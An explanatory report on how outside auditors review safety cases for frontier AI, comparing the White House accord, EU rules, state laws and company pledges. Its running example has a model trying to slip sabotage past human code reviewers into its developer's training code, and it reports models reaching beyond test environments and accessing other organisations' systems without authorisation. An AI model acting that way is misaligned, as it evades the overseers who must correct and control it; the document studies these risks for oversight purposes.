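# Standards and independence for external auditors of frontier AI safety cases

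## What a safety case is and why outsiders review it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds the system normally writes the safety case. Somebody else checks it, and someone with authority, such as a regulator or a board of directors, then decides whether the system may run. Nuclear operators, railways and armed forces have worked this way for decades. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to write safety cases or similar documents, which raises the question of who outside the company should check them.

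*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) identifies two features that distinguish a safety case from other safety paperwork. First, it concerns an outcome. The developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, and a record of thorough testing or good design practice is not enough by itself. Second, the burden of proof lies with the developer, and readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

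### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new AI model to write code for the next six months. Some of that code goes into the system that trains the company's later models, and the model might deliberately insert a harmful change. The company's top-level claim, the conclusion that the whole safety case is meant to establish, is that the model is very unlikely to get a harmful change into the training system during six months of this use. Nobody could check the claim if it didn't specify the use, the period and the type of harm.

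It is still too large to test directly, so the company splits it into sub-claims:

- Every change that the model writes goes to a human code reviewer first.
- Code reviewers catch harmful changes.
- The model has no other route into the training system.

Each sub-claim needs evidence. For the first and last, the company has access logs and a list of the model's permissions. For the middle one, it has the results of an exercise in which staff planted 200 harmful changes among ordinary ones and the code reviewers caught 196. An argument step is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or several sub-claims to the claim above them. Here the step is that if code reviewers check every change and miss only 2 per cent of harmful ones, a harmful change is very unlikely to get through.

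A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. One defeater here is that the staff who planted the changes may have written cruder sabotage than the model would, which casts doubt on the evidence. A reader can find another in the argument step without running any test. Two per cent is the chance that a single attempt goes undetected. If the model made 50 independent attempts, each with that chance, the probability that at least one went undetected would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The top-level claim would then fail even if every piece of evidence were accurate.

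The company could repair the argument by promising to suspend the model as soon as anyone catches a harmful change. The model would then succeed only if its first attempt got through, which brings the figure back to 2 per cent. That repair creates a new defeater, because a code reviewer might mistake sabotage for an honest error and not suspend the model. Some doubt will remain after any number of repairs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) holds that for a safety-critical system the developer must assess the risk from each residual doubt, disclose it and have it accepted.

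Real cases have many more layers, and engineers often draw them as diagrams so that missing steps in the argument are easier to see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found a missing step in a published framework for AI safety cases, which put evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between.

The coding example rests on a control argument, the claim that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm even if it tried. A developer can also argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm (an inability argument), that it reliably does not cause harm although it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have judged it safe (deference). Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case in which risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills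 1,000 people or more. They expected developers to use inability arguments in early AI safety cases but not in later ones, since a model that keeps improving eventually becomes capable of serious harm. They judged the methods for supporting the other three kinds of argument to be much less mature.

### Where the method comes from

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a developer could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. A safety case requires the developer, who usually knows the system best, to do that thinking. Regulators of nuclear sites, petrochemical installations and railways now approve a safety case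 before they license a facility, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires. Aerospace firms and makers of self-driving cars use them too. But there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They rely mostly on the opinion of practitioners, who tend to think the method works.

Google DeepMind (2025) adopted the term in February 2025, defining a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company writes one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a level of ability that could lead to severe harm without mitigation. The company can then no longer argue simply that the model lacks that capability, so the case has to rest largely on safeguards and on evidence about how the model behaves.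 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

Anthropic does similar work under another name. Its policy once required an "affirmative case" about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, after a model crossed a set threshold. In February 2026 the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) conceded, however, that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Later that month it rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports, which cover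 all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the second of these, from August 2026, runs to 186 pages and rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low".

A risk report works as a safety case when the developer uses it to argue that the risk is acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lets the company argue that benefits justify a risk, or that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. Those may be good reasons to go ahead, but they are different from concluding that the risk is acceptably low, and a reviewer has to identify which argument the company is making.

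Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly come at the end, when a developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and explains why it can be released. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument. The criticism seems fair for work that concentrates on the deployment decision. OpenAI's proposal would at least start the argument earlier, during training.

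### Testing, reviewing, checking compliance and certifying

People use "audit" for at least four activities, and a company can truthfully announce an external audit after commissioning any of them.

| Activity | Question | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the model do, and how well do the safeguards work? | An outside team plants its own harmful changes and counts how many get through |
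| Review of the argument | Do the claims and evidence justify the conclusion? | A reviewer notices that a 2 per cent miss rate adds up over 50 attempts |
| Compliance check | Did the company do what its own safety framework promises? | A checker confirms that the exercise took place on schedule and that the right executive signed off |
| Certification | Do the company's controls meet a published standard? | An outside assessor compares access controls with an information-security standard |

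Evaluation and certification are the familiar forms of outside assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists tests of dangerous capabilities by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. It found little evidence that outside assurance extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

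A compliance check is narrower than a safety review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the check doesn't cover the policy's substance. A company could pass this kind of check perfectly even if its framework set the danger threshold in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues therefore insist that a safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a company that follows it will avoid unacceptable risk.

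Evaluation and argument review depend on each other more than the table suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, distinguishes re-running a developer's tests, checking whether those tests measure the right thing, attacking the safeguards directly, and "holistic review" of the whole chain of reasoning, which includes safety case analysis. It warns that holistic reviewers work from documents, which describe safeguards as designed and may miss how they perform under stress. Evaluators have the opposite problem, because a test result means little until someone explains what follows from it. A reviewer's judgement of the risk can also differ from their judgement of the argument. In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that one category of risk was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this.

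### The life of a review

A developer should start drafting the safety case while it is still designing the system. It sketches the argument it hopes to make, sees which claims lack support and keeps records that will later serve as evidence. In nuclear licensing, regulators often comment on early drafts. Internal review follows, ideally by staff who did not write the case. At Anthropic, colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually also seeks feedback from trusted outsiders.

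The external reviewer then receives the case with whatever supporting material the developer will share, asks questions and searches for defeaters. Some reviewers also build a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The developer can respond by correcting the document, gathering more evidence, strengthening a safeguard or narrowing the top-level claim. The reviewer can then check whether the change answers the objection. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the February version of an Anthropic sabotage report and then a revised March version, and published both reviews with an account of the differences.

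The decision comes next, followed by publication, usually of a redacted case and sometimes of the reviewer's findings. The case remains open to revision after that, because a new way around the safeguards, or a change in who may use the model, can invalidate an argument that was sound at release.

Companies do not always follow this order. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before any formal external review begins. Any external reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the company's oversight trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The report also covers models already in public use. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external review before the board and trust consider the report. Until it does, outside criticism comes too late to inform the executives' approval, though it can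 correct the record and influence the next decision. An internal governance body at Google must accept the remaining risk before external deployment, and Google's framework provides for outside involvement only "where required or appropriate".

### Why bring in outsiders, and what it costs

Barrett and colleagues give two reasons why developers are poor judges of their own cases. First, people who have built an argument tend to look for evidence that confirms it. The team that ran the coding exercise, for example, is reassured by 196 catches out of 200. Second, developers work for a company that wants to release the product. Separate internal reviewers can help with the first problem but help much less with the second, because they work for the same company and share its stake in the release. Risk reports do not remove this conflict of interest either. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes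 them as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Time may constrain outside review more than money does. Barrett and colleagues needed six people for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months, to produce one round of comments on one published case. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A three-month review would take up most of that interval before the developer had answered any objections. A full-time team could work faster, though few organisations have the necessary skills.

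External review also risks leaks, since the technical information that makes a review worthwhile is often what a competitor or a hostile state would most like to steal. This risk is a reason to restrict how reviewers work but a weak reason to forgo outside review, because developers can reduce it by letting trusted reviewers see sensitive evidence under controlled conditions.

The objection that outside review gives false reassurance is harder to answer. Safety engineers call cases that merely endorse a decision already made "paper safety", and an outside signature can make such a case more persuasive without making the system any safer. The risk is greater because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A poor review from a respected name could well be worse than no review,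 because decision-makers would rely on it. The objection therefore concerns how outsiders conduct reviews, and it has become pressing because six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Whoever arranges such a review must decide whether the reviewer examines only the model and its test results, or also the safeguards, the staff who run them and the organisation that decides on release. The reviewer also needs both independence and access to confidential material, which are hard to secure together when the developer controls that material and pays the reviewer. The parties must also agree on the review's aim. A reviewer who tries to break the case may find flaws that a friendlier one would miss. Helping to repair the case may make the system safer, but the reviewer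 then has to judge work that is partly their own.

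## What laws and pledges now ask of outside reviewers

Several laws and pledges now involve outsiders in checking frontier AI, but few require anyone outside the company to judge its safety argument. Under the White House accord of September 2026, an outsider checks whether a company's controls work. In Europe, outsiders test the model, and a regulator may examine the argument. California and New York require only disclosure. When a developer's whole argument goes to an external reviewer, the developer has usually promised the review voluntarily and can usually withdraw the promise.

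### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of it signatures, and links its wording to recent incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

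Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
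2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work. The staff who operate the controls report to it, as do the auditors inside and outside the company, and it makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

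The third layer sets a narrower task than reviewing a safety case. For example, at the company whose new model writes code for its training system, an auditor could confirm that every change goes to a human code reviewer, repeat the exercise with planted sabotage, and find that the code reviewers still catch 98 per cent of it. The control would be operating as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to ask whether 98 per cent is good enough, or to work out what happens over 50 attempts. None of the four layers requires a safety case, so the auditor may have no top-level claim to test the controls against, only the company's intentions for them.

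The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different kinds of work. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring either a team that attacks its models or an accounting firm that inspects records of its controls.

Nothing compels a company to do either. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

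#### The deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan, each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" by then to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the new deadlines do not make it binding.

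Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor who starts in December might reasonably be asked to comment on the draft standards, and would then face a self-review threat, the loss of objectivity that comes from judging work one helped to produce. The standards are also internal to each company, so six auditors could apply six different sets.

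The White House has since described the auditor's job more loosely. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its statement that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean continuous oversight, which goes beyond the accord's text, or it could be shorthand. As Stan points out, the auditor has no date by which to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

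#### What the accord leaves open

The most specific public criticism comes from within the auditing business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai imagines a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. The firm's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design the controls, and customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the main risks lay outside the scope.

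Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent checks on the quality of the assessments. Desai also argues that technical evaluators know how models behave and fail, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

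Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and *Fortune* disclosed this alongside the article. Rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring Schellman business. The diagnosis doesn't depend on that interest, since anyone can check it against the accord's short text. The remedy needs more caution, because accreditation in cybersecurity or financial controls is weak evidence that a firm can judge an argument about a deceptive model. A second commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also calls for rules and openly gives one commercial reason for them, which is that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

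The accord also gives the auditor no stated right to see model weights, incident logs, internal deployments or staff. Under its fourth layer, the auditor's reports go to a board committee, so they at least reach directors as well as the managers who run the controls. But the company does not have to publish anything, so the public may learn that an audit took place without learning what the auditor examined or found.

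By 6 December, none of the six companies appeared to have named its auditor for the accord. The closest thing to an appointment was Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture, which Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* ten days before the signing. Accenture may also become Anthropic's auditor under the accord, but the announcement could not have settled that. The choice also shows why Desai's point about commercial relationships matters, since Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients.

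Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. A company choosing an auditor may therefore have to weigh a large firm's business ties against a small specialist safety organisation's political reputation, and the accord includes no test for either.

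### Other federal measures

The remaining federal efforts mostly concern government tests that companies can decline. Newsday reported that an executive order Trump signed earlier in 2026 lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. A White House meeting in August produced another voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government kept its rules private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it requires. In October the task force also told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Incident reports can later give a reviewer valuable evidence against a safety case, but the reporting itself involves no review.

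The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by requiring developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Companies would not choose their evaluator, but the bill focuses on testing systems and does not set up a private profession of safety case reviewers.

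Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing a standards organisation of their own that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

### Europe

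The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it must use another.

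The Code's safety and security chapter nearly requires a safety case, though it does not use the term. Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable, explain the safety margins and describe conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer that did this well would state its top-level claim and disclose some of the defeaters.

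External evaluators have a more limited role. The chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test the model in addition to the company's own tests, but these evaluators do not have to assess the justification in the Model Report. They need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The signatory must attach or link to any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether their input affected its decision to proceed. A March 2025 draft of the Code had called for independent external assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations, and the final text kept the evaluations.

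One of two exemptions lets a signatory skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. This is sensible for small updates, because repeating every test would waste scarce expertise. But the signatory makes the comparison itself, and a series of small updates could add up to a substantially different system.

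The other exemption applies when the signatory searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The chapter's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few competent evaluators available, this exemption was probably unavoidable. But it weakens the incentive to pay for more of them, and a company that offered poor terms or little time might attract no suitable applicants.

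The chapter is much more specific than the accord about what evaluators receive. Evaluators must have adequate access, information, time and resources, and for most risks the Code's indicative minimum for testing is 20 business days. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access for further research, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. That access includes the available versions with the fewest safeguards and any written chains of reasoning the models produce. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules of responsible conduct.

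Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Departing from the Code is not itself an offence, but a company that does so must show that it met the Act in some other way.

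These powers allow for a reviewer whom the developer did not select, which neither the accord nor the Code's own evaluation rules provide for. This expert could examine the justification as well as the model, because the Commission can demand both. However, the Commission does not have to appoint an expert for every model, so the AI Office may be the only outside reader of most safety arguments.

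### California, New York and other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

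California's SB 53 does not require developers to involve outside reviewers. A developer that relied almost entirely on its own staff could comply by describing that arrangement accurately. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have introduced them in 2030, but legislators removed the audit clause before the final vote.

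SB 53 may still strengthen private promises. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer commits in that framework to external review of its safety cases, it is legally bound to allow that review. Companies therefore have a reason to be careful about where they make their promises. Anthropic, for example, issued a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, so a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically carry the California penalty. Companies can also amend their frameworks, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

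New York followed a similar course. When the RAISE Act was introduced in 2025, an annual independent audit was one of its main provisions, but the legislature passed the bill without it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could develop the expertise to assess safety documents, but the act does not require companies to hire an external reviewer.

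Bills introduced in Michigan and Illinois in 2025 would have required large developers to retain an outside auditor every year, chiefly to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The quality of those protocols would have been left largely to the developer. Under California's SB 813, from the same year, the state would designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to seek outside scrutiny without a mandate, but also to prefer whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy.

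### What developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the clearest promise to have outsiders assess an argument. When Anthropic announced the rewritten policy in February 2026, it promised to get external reviews of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety research well, have incentives to be open about the safety of frontier models, and have no major conflicts of interest. They will see the report with few or no redactions and comment publicly on Anthropic's analysis, reasoning and decisions. This is much closer to reviewing a safety case than anything in the accord.

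The promise applies only under certain conditions. Anthropic said at the time that its existing models did not yet meet them, although it was already running trial reviews. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, and an unredacted report does not by itself let them examine the underlying data. A reviewer with only the report on the coding model would learn that staff planted 200 harmful changes but could not check how crude those changes were. Because the policy is Anthropic's own, the company can also rewrite its terms, as it did in February.

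OpenAI's commitments on outside review cover the evidence for safety more than the argument built on it. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company works with third parties to test dangerous capabilities or stress-test safeguards when it judges that a deployment warrants this and suitable testers are available. Its internal safety advisory group may also seek independent expert opinion on the evidence it is reviewing. This could lead to a real review of a safety case, but the group decides whether to ask. Google has similar discretion under its own framework.

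### The duties compared

| Source | Who is covered | What outsiders examine | Who they are | Access | Published? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | "Auditor or evaluator" hired by the company | Not specified | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model, through tests, with two exemptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Adequate access, information and time | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
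| EU AI Act | All providers of models with systemic risk | The model and the company's documents, if the Commission decides to look | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, programming interface, source code | No general duty to publish evaluations | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing compulsory; the company discloses its use of third parties | The company's choice | Not specified | Framework and summaries of assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
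| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No compulsory private review; a state office oversees developers | The company's choice, if any | Not specified for private reviewers | Safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | The reasoning in its Risk Reports, in certain circumstances; procedural compliance about once a year | Reviewers chosen by Anthropic | Report with few or no redactions | Public comments on Risk Reports, requested within 30 days | None in the policy |
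| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Capabilities and safeguards, sometimes evidence, at its discretion | Third parties chosen by OpenAI | Not specified | No general duty | None in the framework |

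## What a reviewer should have to examine

Under the White House accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the accord does not specify how much they should examine. A reviewer could read only the safety case, or could also check the evidence behind it. A third option is to examine the whole company, including internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it), information security and how managers make safety decisions. A wider review catches errors that a narrower one would miss, but it costs more, takes longer and exposes more of the company's secrets.

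### The document alone

A reviewer who reads only the safety case needs no access to the model. If the developer has published the case, any competent outsider can review it without the developer's permission or money, so this is the easiest scope to keep independent. Reading the case alone can also reveal serious flaws. In the coding example, a reader needed only arithmetic to see that a 2 per cent miss rate becomes dangerous over 50 attempts. The Frontier Model Forum lists other reasoning errors that reviewers look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, selecting favourable results, arguing in circles, and assuming that attackers will overlook simple techniques.

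But the reader has to take every fact on trust. The company might have run its exercise with only its most experienced code reviewers, or its list of the model's permissions might be out of date, and the document might not mention either. A document review can therefore show only that the top-level claim follows if the evidence is as the company describes it. Even that takes a long time, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's case showed.

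### The evidence beneath the document

Reviewers who go on to check the evidence can do so in two ways, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation and robustness. In confirmation, they examine the developer's work, for example by repeating its tests or asking whether those tests measure the right thing. In a robustness assessment, they test the developer's claims with their own methods.

Repeating a company's test and running a harder one can give different answers. Suppose a company reports that its code reviewers caught 196 of 200 harmful changes. Outsiders repeat the exercise with the same changes and new reviewers, who also catch 196, which confirms the company's figure. A second outside team then writes 200 subtler changes, and the reviewers catch only 170. The company reported its result accurately, but the safety case needs the miss rate against the subtler sabotage, which is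 15 per cent.

Each method misses some problems. Repeating a test can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran it, which a reviewer could not find by reading the design alone. Studying the design can reveal that a hacking contest measures skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack real systems, which repeating the test would not show. Outsiders who choose their own methods may find dangers that the developer never considered, but their results depend heavily on their skill, so their failure to break a safeguard is reassuring only to the extent that they are good at breaking safeguards.

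The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outsiders design specialised tests for the developer or provide extra staff at busy times. This can improve a safety case, but because the outsiders are producing evidence for it, someone else should review their work.

Checking evidence is expensive. To repeat a test, reviewers may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a model nearly identical to the one tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that an audit of one system, lasting a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

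The Frontier Model Forum suggests saving effort by using targeted confirmation for models that are far from dangerous capability thresholds and adding robustness assessments as they get closer. This is a sensible way to use scarce evaluators, but the developer's own tests usually establish how far a model is from a threshold. If those tests overestimate the distance, the model would also miss the closer examination that might reveal the mistake. Outsiders should at least check that result by their own methods.

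### The company as a whole

The widest scope comes from Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and also to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Two of their eight principles settle what auditors examine, namely four categories of risk and the whole organisation. The other six concern how auditors work:

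- They state how much confidence the audit supports, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels.
- They get deep access to confidential material under secure conditions.
- They keep their conclusions up to date as systems change.
- They are independent and expert.
- They follow a rigorous process but choose their own methods.
- They report clearly.

The four categories of risk are:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons.
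- **Unintended behaviour**, which ranges from an AI system deleting critical files to one resisting human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of user data or of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on chatbots or AI systems that encourage self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The check is useful, but it cannot show that the list covers catastrophes that have not yet happened. The fourth category is the least settled. Company policies include it only in part, and the California and New York laws leave it out. Brundage and colleagues deliberately omitted slow changes to society, such as people losing skills as they rely on AI.

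Their argument for examining the whole company is that an audit can be right about the part it studied and wrong about the company's risk. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four forms, each of which could affect the company in the coding example:

1. The auditor examines the public model, while engineers use a more dangerous internal version.
2. The auditor tests the right model, but the company later gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
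3. Each component is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still cause harm when software links many of its actions together.
4. The public service is well protected, but the systems that store the weights are not.

To avoid these errors, auditors would study models, the software around them, computing hardware, and governance. Records of computing use might reveal a large undisclosed training run. Evidence about governance, such as who wrote a document and what incentives they had, helps auditors decide how far to trust that document.

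Audits cost more as reviewers get wider access. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a months-long audit that also covers company practices costs $1 million or more, and that continuous oversight costs several million dollars a year. Wider access also creates more opportunities for leaks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also warn that employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, legal trouble or losing a well-paid job.

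There is also no agreed method for combining findings about models, hardware and management into one judgement of a company. In a safety case review, by contrast, reviewers can ask whether the evidence supports a single top-level claim. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing an "organizational safety and security case" to combine company-wide findings, but say that this needs research. Until such a method exists, a company-wide audit may examine much more than a safety case review and reach a vaguer conclusion.

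### How a sound review can mislead

Suppose the company with the coding model also sells it to the public. It writes a safety case claiming that customers cannot get substantial help in making a biological weapon from the public service. The case relies on filters that block dangerous requests. A reviewer examines the filters and the company's test results, and a team of biologists spends a month trying and failing to get past the filters. The reviewer concludes, correctly, that the evidence supports the claim. The company announces that independent experts have validated its safety case, and news reports call the model safe.

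Nobody has reviewed the unfiltered version that the company's engineers use to write training code. The biologists' month of work is no evidence about sabotage, but a director or customer who reads the announcement could easily think it is. A clear report would help. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to name the risks it covers and explain any exclusions. They also want the auditor to attest that any summary the company publishes is fair.

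The other gap would remain even if the report were clear. Forty contractors can reach the server that holds the model's weights, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model without filters. The company's claim remains true as worded because it mentions only the public service, but the danger that worried readers is still there. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the top-level claim covers the harm that matters, and whether the safeguards depend on something nobody has examined.

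### Why testing the product is not enough

A test shows how a system performed under particular conditions, and the organisation largely determines whether those conditions last. The company may have run its sabotage exercise in a quiet week. Before a product launch, each code reviewer might have three times as many changes to read, and managers might let urgent ones skip review. Repeating the exercise in another quiet week would produce the same reassuring 98 per cent. An auditor would find the problem by examining workload records and a log of exceptions, and by interviewing the code reviewers.

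Older safety standards require this kind of evidence. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted international practice into US government guidance for computer-controlled mining machines. Under this guidance, an independent assessor examines the manufacturer's work processes, design, development and testing, as well as the safety file, the document that sets out the proof of safety. The assessor selects tests and watches them, interviews staff, and checks how the manufacturer controls changes. The final report must list every safety claim that lacks sufficient support.

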